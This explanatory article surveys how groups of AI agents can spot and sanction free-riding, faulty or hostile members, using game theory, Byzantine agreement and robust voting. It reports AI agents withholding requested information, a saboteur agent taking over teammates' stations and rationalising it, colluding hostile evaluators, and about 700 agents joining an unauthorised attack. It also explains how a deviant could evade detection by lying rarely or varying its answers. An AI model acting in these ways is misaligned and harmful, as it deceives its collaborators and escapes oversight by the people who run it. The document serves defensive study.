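# How groups of AI agents can detect and sanction free-riders and deviants

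## What counts as free-riding or deviating, and what can a group do about it?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share a task or a resource. Each agent is typically a language model with tools for reading files, running programs and messaging the others. Firms now run groups ranging from two or three agents to several hundred. An agent may contribute less than its share, break a rule that the rest keep, or actively work against the others. The other agents, or the people who run them, then have to identify the agent responsible and penalize it enough that it stops. Game theorists and designers of distributed computer systems worked on this problem long before language models existed, and many of the methods people now try on AI agents come from that work.

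Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, built a test bed in which five coding agents share a machine that serves one agent at a time. Each agent has to rebuild a different program from its executable file and documentation, and running the program is the only way to learn what it does. Every agent starts with 1,000 credits and, in the basic setting, has 25 minutes per program. To get machine time, an agent states which place in the queue it wants, how long it wants the machine, and how many credits it bids. The agents may then message each other privately, and each votes on the queue order.

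The instructions made bids the main criterion, but newer models began to trade favours, track who had honoured earlier deals and form standing alliances. With some models, an alliance shut out an agent with a similar claim in a few per cent of rounds. Kumar and colleagues left for later work the question of whether agents would punish another agent for breaking a deal.

Shared codebases cause similar trouble. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an early set-up at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which agents of equal status claimed tasks by locking them. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. After the engineers replaced the locks, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. People would call this slacking in a human team, but it is less clear what to call it in software.

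### Free-riders, faulty agents and hostile agents

A free-rider is an agent that takes its share of a joint benefit while contributing less than the rules require or the group expects. A deviant is any agent whose conduct departs from the agreed rule, whether through free-riding, error or hostile intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that contributing can mean giving something up or holding back. An agent gives something up when it writes tests for everybody, and holds back when it leaves the shared machine as soon as it has finished.

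Both definitions concern what an agent does, whatever its motive. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents with interests of their own, such as traders in a market, from planners, executors and reviewers whose roles all serve one goal. Agents of the second kind can free-ride too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes two agents trained together to solve problems, one of which often output blanks and left the work to its partner.

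A faulty agent follows the rules but makes mistakes, while a hostile one breaks them to do damage. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) call both "Byzantine", the term in distributed computing for an agent that may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different messages to different peers. They assume that nobody else can tell the two apart, which is a natural assumption because a wrong number in a message looks the same whether the sender miscalculated or lied.

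Low output is just as ambiguous. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave groups of ten agents tasks that required information held by other members. An agent neither gained nor lost anything by sending information, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue. Groups running OpenAI's o3, now an old model, completed 17% of what perfect play achieves, and groups running GPT-4.1-mini completed 6%.

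To find the cause, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When software made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, output stayed at 15%, which means o3 was withholding what it was asked for. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14% even when software answered every request, so it largely could not do the work.

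In the unaided runs, o3 answered 60% of requests but submitted only 45% of the tasks it could have submitted, so its ordinary activity record would have wrongly suggested clumsiness. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld, while explicit step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of those that struggled to execute. Fining an agent for something it cannot do presumably achieves very little.

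A group of agents can fail even when none of them deviates. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents separate requests that touched the same code in conflicting ways. A single agent (Claude Opus 4.8) that saw both requests satisfied them 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, neither aware of the other, did so 16% of the time, although each generally passed its own tests. Carlini saw something similar on a real project, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, where all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. These are coordination problems, in which the agents lack information but have no conflict of interest, so punishing them would be a mistake.

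A deviant can also seem cooperative. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put a misbehaving agent into teams of four playing a cooking game. One version of the agent did useful work but kept taking over other agents' stations, and when its teammates raised this, it said the job was partly its own. At first, the teammates rearranged their own roles instead of blaming it.

### What withholding pays

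Economists study the incentive to free-ride with the public goods game, in which each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. The rules multiply the pool and share it equally. A player's payoff is

payoff = e − c + m × C

where e is the endowment, c the player's own contribution, C the sum of all contributions and m the marginal per-capita return, meaning what each player gets back from one unit in the pool. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write m as the multiplier divided by the number of players. There is a dilemma whenever m is below 1, so that a contributed point returns less than a point to the agent that gave it, while m times the number of players is above 1, so that the group as a whole gains.

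In an example where m is 0.5, five agents each have 10 points of computing time. Each agent spends all of its points either on its own work or on a test suite that all five use.

| Free-riders | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 95 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| 5 | – | 10 | 50 |

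If all five agents contribute their 10 points, the pool holds 50 and each agent gets half of that, 25. A lone free-rider keeps its 10 and still collects half of the remaining 40, so it ends with 30 while the others get 20. Withholding gains an agent 5 points whatever the others do, because each point it keeps is worth 1 to it and would have returned only 0.5 from the pool. Each agent that stops contributing reduces the group total by 15. If two agents free-ride, each still gets 25, the same as under full cooperation, so neither has much reason to notice that anything is wrong.

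Real groups often don't fit the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a small group, with an important good at stake, contributing may serve an agent's own interest when few others do it. For example, an agent might benefit from maintaining a test suite even if no one else does. In games where the group has to reach a fixed target, the temptation to free-ride depends on how the other members behave. Most of the models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gave less as the number of generous partners rose. Language models also don't reliably play the selfish strategy in the standard game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that some gave nearly everything and some gave little.

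### Sanctions, and how large they must be

The simplest response to a free-rider is to stop contributing. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains that the cooperators then lose the benefits of cooperation too. In the example, if the four contributors stop, the lone free-rider drops from 30 points to 10 and each contributor drops from 20 to 10, so the contributors lose 40 points in total to take 20 from the free-rider.

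A sanction penalises one agent. A group can fine an agent only if the agent owns something, such as the credits in SCARCE. Where agents pool answers, the others can give a suspect's answer less weight. In the protocol from Lee and colleagues' study of Byzantine faults, each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards a limited number of the lowest-scoring ones and weights the rest by score. It ignores neighbours' confidence ratings of their own answers, because a hostile agent would claim to be certain. The operator can go further and remove an agent by cutting off its access or shutting it down.

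Losing reputation works as a sanction only if someone remembers what the agent did. With GLM-5.3, one of the models in SCARCE, Kumar and colleagues saw appeals to reputation in 6% of rounds and reciprocal deals in 18%; both fell to zero when they removed the agents' memory. Developers can also lower the reward that an agent receives in training for free-riding, but this changes later versions of the model and doesn't address the case at hand. The arithmetic below is based on the assumption that an agent treats these sanctions as losses, though a given agent may not.

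Let g be what an agent gains by deviating and F the penalty. The group punishes a deviant with probability p. With probability q it punishes an honest agent by mistake, a false positive. Deviating then changes an agent's payoff by g − pF on average. Complying changes it by −qF, because honest agents sometimes pay too. Complying is at least as good when −qF ≥ g − pF, which rearranges to

(p − q)F ≥ g.

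In the five-agent game, the gain from free-riding, g, is 5. If the group catches half of the free-riders (p = 0.5) and wrongly punishes one honest agent in ten (q = 0.1), the penalty F must be at least 5 / 0.4, or 12.5. At that penalty, a lone free-rider averages 30 − 6.25 and a contributor 25 − 1.25, which both equal 23.75. Without false positives, a penalty of 10 would be enough. If q rises to 0.3, the penalty must be at least 25, and once q equals p, no penalty works. Even 12.5 is more than the 10 points an agent started with, so limits on what an agent can lose matter even at the lower error rate.

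A group can save money by checking half as often and doubling the penalty. Because p and q both halve while F doubles, the condition still holds and the average loss to an honest agent, qF, stays at 1.25. The group can lower that loss by using a check that better distinguishes honest agents from deviants, but not by changing how often it runs the same check.

In the formula, wrongful punishment matters as much as missed deviants, because adding a point to q weakens deterrence exactly as much as taking a point off p. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this as the standard result in the economics of law enforcement. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that the effect depends on the type of mistake. If a checker mistakes an agent's honest work for sabotage, honesty did not protect the agent, so it has less reason to be honest. If the checker blames an agent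 for a build that a different agent broke, the first agent runs that risk whether or not it behaves. Mistakes about identity therefore raise p and q equally and don't change the difference between them, at least as long as blaming the wrong agent does not also shield the real culprit. When agents commit code under separate accounts, it should be easier to identify who did the work than to judge whether it was honest, so the errors that remain are the more damaging kind, in which honest work is mistaken for sabotage.

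### Who does the punishing

Someone has to watch for free-riders and pay to punish them. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, a punisher pays 1 point to take 3 from another player, so a fine of 12.5 points costs about 4.2. If the fine gets the free-rider to contribute again, every other agent gains 5 points per round, including those that paid nothing towards the fine. Each agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else. This makes punishment a public good too, and agents that contribute to the pool but not to enforcement are called second-order free-riders.

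Watching for deviants can reduce a group's output when there are none. In the cooking game, Heo and colleagues told the agents to work out who was causing each breakdown and to confront that agent. This helped teams with the saboteur that was hardest to diagnose, but it cut the output of teams with no saboteur by 37.5%.

Agents could punish those that fail to punish, but this also uses resources, so the same problem recurs at each further level. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, tested a solution with human players. Groups of four played a public goods game, after which each member could pay up to 9 points into a punishment fund. When each point in the fund took one point from its target, contributions became high only under the rule that punished members who had not paid into the fund before those who had not contributed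 to the public good. In the reverse order, the fund ran out before it reached the members who had not paid into it, so paying in was never worthwhile.

When each point in the fund took off three, money was plentiful and either order worked, as long as the rule punished non-payers at some stage. So the regress seems less serious in practice than in theory. But in the scarce-money experiment, the groups with high contributions ended no richer than those that punished only non-contributors, because enforcement used up the gains.

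### Three situations

How far a group gets with any of this depends on what its members can compare and on how many of them are honest.

The most favourable case is when several agents work on the same or similar tasks and most of them are honest. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Byzantine faults, for example, seven agents, of which one is hostile and two are weak, answer the same mathematics problem. In such cases, an answer that disagrees with the rest is some evidence against the agent that gave it, and p can be well above q.

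When deviants hold more than half of the seats or voting weight, the same comparison singles out the honest agents. In the deterrence condition, q then exceeds p, the left-hand side becomes negative, and a heavier penalty only puts honest agents at a greater disadvantage. This can happen without collusion. If most of the agents run on one model and share its mistake, they will outvote the agent that got it right.

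A group may also be unable to compare its agents' outputs, whatever share of the agents is honest. The five workers in SCARCE each rebuild a different program, so one worker's code can't be used to check another's. In other groups, the agents do different parts of one job and only the finished product is visible, or they give opinions on a question for which nobody has the ground truth (the independently known correct answer). The group then needs another source of evidence to separate p from q.

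## How can a group spot a deviant when outputs can be compared?

When several agents do the same task, which engineers call redundancy, the group can compare their outputs and look for one that doesn't fit. Suppose seven agents each estimate how many hours a data migration will take, and they report 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 90 and 95. A person can easily see that 90 and 95 are odd, but a program needs a rule to identify them.

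One rule is to take the mean and flag any report far from it. Here the mean is about 34, which is far from all seven reports. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 37, so 90 and 95 are only about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. A common cutoff of two standard deviations would flag no one, because the two outliers inflate the standard deviation.

The median, the middle value after sorting, is 11. Five reports lie within 1 of it and the other two lie 79 and 84 away, so almost any threshold flags the same two agents. If those two had each reported a million hours, the mean would have risen to about 286,000, but the median would still be 11.

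This rule only measures distance. The two agents may have lied or miscalculated, or they may be the only ones that noticed how big the database is.

### How many deviants a group can withstand

The median of seven reports is the fourth in order. If at most three agents deviate, at least one of the four reports at or below the median is honest, and so is at least one of the four at or above it. The median therefore lies between two honest reports, whatever the deviants report. The same argument works for any minority of deviants. If more than half of the agents deviate, it fails and the group needs other methods.

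The deviants can still push the median to the edge of the honest range, so the median protects a group well only when its honest members roughly agree. If the honest reports are 10, 10, 11 and 12, three deviants that report 90 move the median to 12, which does little harm. If the honest reports are 10, 20, 50 and 80, the same three deviants move it to 80.

The argument also assumes that everyone sees the same seven numbers. A Byzantine agent can tell one peer 10 and another 90, so honest agents may compute different medians and suspect different culprits. Getting them to agree on one value is a separate problem. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) models it as generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The paper proves that with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can do this only if they make up more than two-thirds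 of the group, which means a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to withstand m traitors.

Teaching notes from Imperial College London show why three generals cannot cope with one traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Loyal lieutenants must act alike, and if the commander is loyal they must obey. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second says that the commander ordered a retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must attack. But if the commander sent two different orders, the second lieutenant is loyal and has the same doubt about the first. If each follows the order he received, one attacks and the other retreats. The first lieutenant receives identical messages in both cases, so no rule can get both right. Larger groups have the same problem when a third of their members are traitors,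 because they can be divided into three camps that stand in for the three generals.

Signatures remove the ambiguity because the second lieutenant can't forge a signed order to retreat, and if the commander signed both orders, they prove that he is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unforgeable signatures the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. Two contradictory signed messages are also better evidence against an agent than distance from a median, since nobody has to know which message is true. But signatures don't help against an agent that tells everyone the same falsehood.

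| Task | Byzantine agents the group can withstand | In a group of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on one value through unsigned messages | Fewer than a third | 2 |
| Agree on one value through signed messages | Any number | Any number |
| Keep the median within the honest range when all see the same reports | Fewer than half | 3 |

A firm that runs all its agents can give them a shared log that none of them can alter, and then the one-third limit shouldn't matter. It matters more when agents with different owners message each other directly.

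### Scoring answers with a panel

A median can only be taken of numbers, but language-model agents mostly produce text. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) deals with this through a system called DecentLLMs, in which worker agents write answers and a second group of evaluator agents scores them. Jo and Park assume that Byzantine agents may collude, stay silent, insert advertisements into answers, send different messages to different peers, or give each other full marks and honest agents zero. Honest agents must form a majority in each group.

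The workers answer a prompt in parallel, without seeing each other's work. They send their answers through a broadcast protocol that ensures every evaluator receives the same text. Each evaluator marks each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it invents facts or contains faulty logic. The evaluators exchange their marks, and each computes the geometric median of the marks for every answer. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' marks, and with a single criterion it would be the ordinary median. The answer with the highest score wins.

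On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, the system chose a correct answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for systems in which a leader proposes one answer and the others vote on it. However, they did not run those systems. They assumed that the leader's proposal would rank about a third or halfway down the list of answers, so the comparison mainly shows that the top-ranked answer tends to be better than a middle-ranked one.

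A test with hostile evaluators is more informative, although it covers only one question. Nine honest workers and one Byzantine worker answered the question, and eight honest evaluators scored the answers. Jo and Park then added hostile evaluators one at a time, each giving 100 to the Byzantine worker's answer and zero to the rest. A correct answer still won with up to six hostile evaluators, but the Byzantine worker's answer won with seven, even though the honest evaluators outnumbered the hostile ones eight to seven.

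The geometric median guarantees only that a minority can't move the result arbitrarily far, which gives little protection on a scale that ends at 20. In this case the ordinary median of the total marks would have done better. Seven added zeros would lower the best answer's median only to its lowest honest mark, 66, and seven added full marks would raise the Byzantine answer's median only to its highest honest mark, 39. The attack was also crude. The Byzantine worker's answer contained advertisements and altered numbers, so honest evaluators marked it low. Jo and Park acknowledge that a bad answer that honest evaluators rate highly would be harder to keep out.

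### Letting each agent filter its neighbours

Lee and colleagues built a protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, that uses no separate evaluators. They assume that a reliable agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours.

An agent answers the problem and rates its own answer between 0 and 1, then rates every neighbour's answer. It discards the F lowest-rated answers among those it rated below its own, or all of those if there are fewer than F. It reads the remaining answers with their ratings, then either writes a new answer or keeps its old one. In the experiments, F was 3 and the agents repeated this for six rounds.

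If every agent ignores some of its neighbours, a sparse network can split into groups that no longer hear from each other. Lee and colleagues therefore require a network in which, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. This ensures that at least one agent's information can still reach everyone else after each agent ignores F neighbours.

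In two tests, the new protocol outperformed an earlier one that relies on agents' own statements of confidence. In the first, four strong agents, two weak ones and a hostile one that always claimed full confidence worked on 100 mathematics problems. After six rounds, the honest agents' majority answer was correct on 78 to 79% of problems under the new protocol, depending on the network, and on 38 to 49% under the old one. In the second, four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol faced three hostile agents on problems from a mathematics contest. The honest agents' majority answer was correct 93% of the time under the new protocol and 10% under the old one.

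The comparison puts the old protocol at a disadvantage, because the attacker falsified the very signal that protocol trusts. In the contest test, all four strong agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. A majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four to three, so the six rounds of discussion made the group slightly worse. The discussion also took 91 model calls per problem, while a vote needs seven.

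In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found much the same in groups without hostile agents. Across seven benchmarks, one small model averaged 72% alone, while five copies of it reached 77% by voting on their first answers and at most 74% by debating. But someone has to count the votes, and voting doesn't improve any individual agent's answer. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the weak agents' scores on mathematics problems rose from 43% to 60%. Such an improvement depends on the agents recognising a better answer, since an overconfident agent can discard correct answers and stay wrong.

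### Ignoring a deviant and identifying one

Both designs limit a deviant's influence without identifying it. In Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent decides for itself whose answers to drop, and may drop a neighbour's answer in one round and keep it in the next. An agent with one bad neighbour and a limit of three dropped answers may also drop two good ones. This does little harm when a dropped answer is only ignored, but if every drop carried a fine, honest neighbours would be fined despite doing nothing wrong.

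DecentLLMs selects an answer and stores the evaluators' signed marks on a blockchain, so that operators can later use them to change who belongs to each group. Jo and Park don't give a rule for doing this, but one option is to measure how far each evaluator's marks lie from the scores the group arrived at. In a run with eight honest evaluators and one Byzantine evaluator, the Byzantine evaluator was off by an average of 68 points out of 100 across the ten answers, while the honest evaluators were off by between 10 and 19. Any threshold between 19 and 68 would have caught only the deviant in that run.

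Judging evaluators by single marks works much worse. If the group flagged every mark more than 20 points from the group's score, it would flag all eight honest evaluators at least once. At 40 points, it would still flag three. The honest evaluators disagreed a lot. For example, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer 94, while Qwen3-235B, another language model, gave the same answer 17.

In the deterrence condition, averaging over many answers lowers q, the chance of punishing an honest agent, while p stays high as long as the deviant misbehaves consistently. A more careful deviant could exploit this by lying only once, which may be all it needs. If the Byzantine evaluator had marked nine answers like a typical honest evaluator and lied about one, its average error would have been about 19 points, the same as the most erratic honest evaluator's.

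### How much honest agents differ

Honest agents can disagree even when they run on the same model, because a language model's choice of words is partly random. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave the same questions to up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is now old. The copies' first answers almost always matched on difficult multiple-choice questions, but on mathematics problems that required a numerical answer, two randomly chosen copies agreed only about half the time.

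A threshold that works for the multiple-choice questions would therefore flag a large share of honest agents on the mathematics problems. It would also flag some correct answers, because accuracy on those problems started at about 10% and an agent with the right number was often in the minority. The group needs to know how much honest agents normally differ on each type of task before it can decide what counts as suspicious. Programs written by honest agents rarely match line by line, so for code it makes more sense to compare which tests each program passes, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did in a small pilot.

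### When agents make the same mistakes

Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right when agents tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

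Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the first model accepts a share a of false claims and the second a share b, then

chance that both accept = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8%, and neither model raises an objection in any of those cases.

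Pairing models from different developers may reduce joint mistakes only slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, such pairing lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example with 20% error rates, that drop would reduce joint mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured reduction was smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations, joint mistakes rose slightly. The correlation accounts for only part of the joint mistakes, and a more independent partner may also be less accurate.

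The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If N agents have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and checked them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time.

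Five of Kohli's judges were worth about two independent votes. If the five agents that reported 10 to 12 hours for the data migration were equally correlated, their reports would also count for about two. The reports of 90 and 95 hours would count for nearly as much if those two agents had worked independently of each other. The split would then be close to even, and fining the two agents on that evidence would be reckless.

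Bertalanič and Fortuna extend the formula to groups whose correlation changes with size. Their effective number of independent agents is

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

where c sets how much the agents' answers overlap, and β how quickly the overlap shrinks as the group grows. If β is 0, the overlap never shrinks, and N_eff can't rise above 1/c however many agents join. For copies of Qwen2.5-7B that debated the mathematics problems, c was 0.57 and β was 0.014. With thirty agents, 30^(−0.014) is about 0.95, so the denominator is 1 + 0.57 × 29 × 0.95, or 16.7, and the effective number is 30 / 16.7, or about 1.8. The measured value was 1.79. Ten agents already give 1.7, so the other twenty add almost nothing.

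The formula fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and type of communication that the researchers tried. Values of c and β estimated from groups of up to five agents predicted the results for groups of up to thirty with an average error of 5 to 12%, depending on the model. The groups were mostly small models with equal roles and no tools, so it is less certain how well the formula describes teams of current coding agents.

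The name comes from Maximilien Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, in which each person contributed less as the team grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the comparison only to describe the shape of the curve and do not claim the agents are loafing. An agent in a group of thirty can work as hard as it would alone and still add almost no new information, so its low marginal contribution is not evidence of free-riding.

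Their main measure counts how varied the answers are, which can overstate how much independent evidence a group has. When thirty agents reconsidered their own answers to the mathematics problems without seeing anyone else's, the effective number was 6.1 by this measure, but only about 1.4 when measured by whether the answers were right or wrong. Agents can get a number wrong in many ways, and varied wrong answers don't make the group more likely to be right.

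Discussion makes agents' errors overlap more. After debate, all thirty agents gave the same wrong answer on 26% of the mathematics problems, compared with 3% when they only reconsidered their own answers. On graduate-level science questions, the figure after debate was 48%. A group that wants to use disagreement as evidence should therefore collect answers before its agents talk to each other, as DecentLLMs does.

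Mixing models helps somewhat. Thirty debating agents from three model families had an effective number of 2.25 on the mathematics problems, up from 1.79 for copies of one model. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, however, reports substantial gains from mixing models, prompts or tools where adding identical agents brings little. In Kohli's panel, cleverer ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The gap was narrower on easier tasks, falling from 22 percentage points where the panel was right 72% of the time to 8 where it was right 89% of the time. Better models also make fewer mistakes that they could share, though they may resemble each other more.

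Longer records solve the problem of random disagreement, because an honest evaluator's erratic marks average out over ten answers, but they don't solve the problem of a shared blind spot, which produces the same error each time it comes up. An agent that gets those cases right will repeatedly dissent from the others, so its record will look like a persistent deviant's. Someone has to check the agent's answers on their merits before the group punishes it.

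## What can be done when the deviants are the majority?

Suppose five agents report which of two patches fixes a bug. Three report A and two report B. If the three are honest, A is right and the other two are deviants. If the three are lying, B is right and the honest agents are outnumbered. The reports are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same verdict in both and be wrong in one. A longer record doesn't help, because three agents can lie as consistently over a hundred questions as they can tell the truth.

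Trusting the majority assumes that most agents are behaving well. That is often a reasonable assumption, but majorities of AI agents do misbehave. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on another company.

The problem arises only if the deviants agree with each other. If the three wrong agents had named three different patches, B would have won with two votes. A deviant majority is most dangerous when its members coordinate, or when they make the same mistake, as copies of one model tend to. The group then needs information from outside the reports, such as a test run of both patches or a confession from one of the liars.

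### Settling for a short list

A group that can't identify the right answer may still be able to narrow the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies learning when only a fraction α of the data is genuine and an adversary may have chosen the rest. When α is a half or less, the learner returns several candidate answers instead of one, which is called list-decodable learning. A problem is (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m candidates, at least one of which is within ε of the truth.

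For example, twelve agents estimate how many hours a data migration will take. The group assumes that at least four of them are honest and that honest agents roughly agree. The reports form three clusters: 10, 10, 11 and 12; 40, 41, 41 and 43; and 90, 92, 93 and 95. Any of them could come from the honest agents, so the list of possible answers is about 11, 41 and 93 hours.

The deviants can't make this list much longer, because each candidate needs at least four supporters and twelve agents can form at most three separate clusters of four. A deviant could instead report a number close to the honest ones, but that would shift their average only slightly. Charikar and colleagues explain intuitively that the method works because false data either resemble the genuine data and do little harm, or differ enough to form their own cluster.

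The guarantee weakens as the honest share, α, shrinks. If honest reports have a spread of σ, the best candidate's error is at most about σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is 2σ when a quarter of the reports are honest and 10σ when one in a hundred is. The guarantee also assumes that honest reports are independent draws from one well-behaved distribution. If the honest agents all run on a model that underestimates migrations, every candidate on the list may be wrong.

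The group needs a little trusted data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect about log(m) verified data points to be enough to choose among m candidates. In the migration example, an estimate from one trusted agent would probably be enough. Until the group has that estimate, it has no basis for sanctions, because each candidate implies a different set of culprits.

### Surprisingly popular answers

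Another approach is to ask each agent for its own answer and a prediction of the others' answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed this in 2017 for groups of people. Their rule is to pick the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted.

In the example with two patches, suppose the three agents that chose A expect 90% of the group to choose it. The two that chose B know that A looks right at first glance, so they expect 70% to choose A. The average prediction for A is (3 × 90 + 2 × 70) / 5, or 82%, but A gets only 60% of the votes. B gets 40%, more than the 18% the group expected, so it is "surprisingly popular" and wins. The rule uses the fact that people who know the right answer often also know the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't realise there is an alternative.

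This can correct an honest misconception, but it does little against liars who know the rule. If the three agents that chose A also falsely predict that only 10% will choose it, the average prediction drops to 34%. A wins because its actual share, 60%, is higher than predicted.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, studied the rule for language models. They did not ask the models for predictions. They estimated them from past answers, by measuring how often one model gives a certain answer when another gives the same or a different one. An answer's score is then

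score = votes received − votes expected

and the answer with the highest score wins. Majority voting works the same way except that it expects the same number of votes for every answer. Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer's average score is at least as high under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule.

In one example, two agents are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. Because the reliable agents always agree, each one's vote raises the rule's expected vote count for the right answer, which comes to about 2.3. The right answer received only 2 votes, so the rule picks the wrong one. Over all cases in this example, the rule is right three-quarters of the time, while majority voting with random tie-breaks is right seven-eighths of the time.

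Ai and colleagues explain that crowds of people often share a bias that the rule can correct, but that language models have less of this bias. When most agents are right, the rule mainly penalises the right answer for being predictable. In a simulation with two options and four agents that were right 60 to 90% of the time, the rule scored 80% and majority voting scored 85%.

But the proof assumes that agents make independent errors and that none of them does worse than guessing. An agent that lies consistently does worse than guessing, so the result doesn't cover a hostile majority. Ai and colleagues suggest excluding agents that do worse than guessing, but a group with a deviant majority would first have to identify them, which is the original problem.

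They also tested questions on which at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17% of these. The best alternative, which estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of answers and weights its vote accordingly, was still right on only 25%.

### Counting copies as one vote

If many agents run on the same model, the group can treat them as one voter. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested this with thirteen agents built on five small open models. Six ran on Llama 3.2 and correctly answered 43 to 49% of 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Four ran on Qwen2.5 and correctly answered 76 to 83%.

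The usual statistical methods for combining conflicting sources estimate an agent's reliability from how often it agrees with the emerging consensus. In this group, they did worse than majority voting. The best-known method, Dawid–Skene, scored 50%, compared with 62% for majority voting, because it treated the six Llama agents as the most reliable. It gave the Llama majority's answer on almost 99% of questions.

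Berti-Equille's method gives each agent a weight of 1 divided by the number of agents that share its base model. Suppose all six Llama agents choose A, the four Qwen agents choose B, and one agent on another model also chooses B. A wins an ordinary vote by six to five. With the weights, B wins by two to one. This method scored 72% without using any known answers. It also raised the score on a larger set of 10,000 questions, but only from 67% to 71%.

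If the agents' base models are unknown, the method can group agents that often give the same answers. Berti-Equille tested both versions by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question in a science benchmark. Majority voting collapsed once these agents outnumbered the rest. The weighted vote stayed about 86% accurate when the method was told that the added agents shared a base model, and about 72% accurate when it inferred this from their answers. A coalition would be harder to find if its agents gave varied answers most of the time and agreed only when it mattered.

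A third version, which grouped agents that made the same mistakes, scored only about 46%. Shared mistakes seem like better evidence of copying than agreement alone, but they are hard to identify when the copies dominate the vote, because the copies' wrong answers then look right.

Discounting copies can make a group less accurate when the copies are the best agents. Berti-Equille tested 713 smaller groups of the thirteen agents on each of four benchmarks. On MMLU, when the largest family of agents was weaker than the rest, discounting copies beat majority voting in 98% of the randomly chosen groups, by a median of 10 percentage points. When the largest family was the most accurate, discounting lost to majority voting in 84% of them, by a median of 3 points.

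A user would need to know which of these situations applies, and Berti-Equille found no way to tell without known answers. She tried two statistics, one of which was how often the largest family agreed with everyone else, but across all the benchmarks combined, both were barely better than chance. As with the five agents, a large bloc that agrees with itself produces similar voting patterns whether it is right or wrong.

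The same tests included the variant that Ai and colleagues recommend in place of the surprisingly popular rule. This variant bases its expectations on the answers agents did not give. It did not significantly beat majority voting on any of the four benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, it scored 53%, compared with 65% for majority voting.

### What twenty known answers are worth

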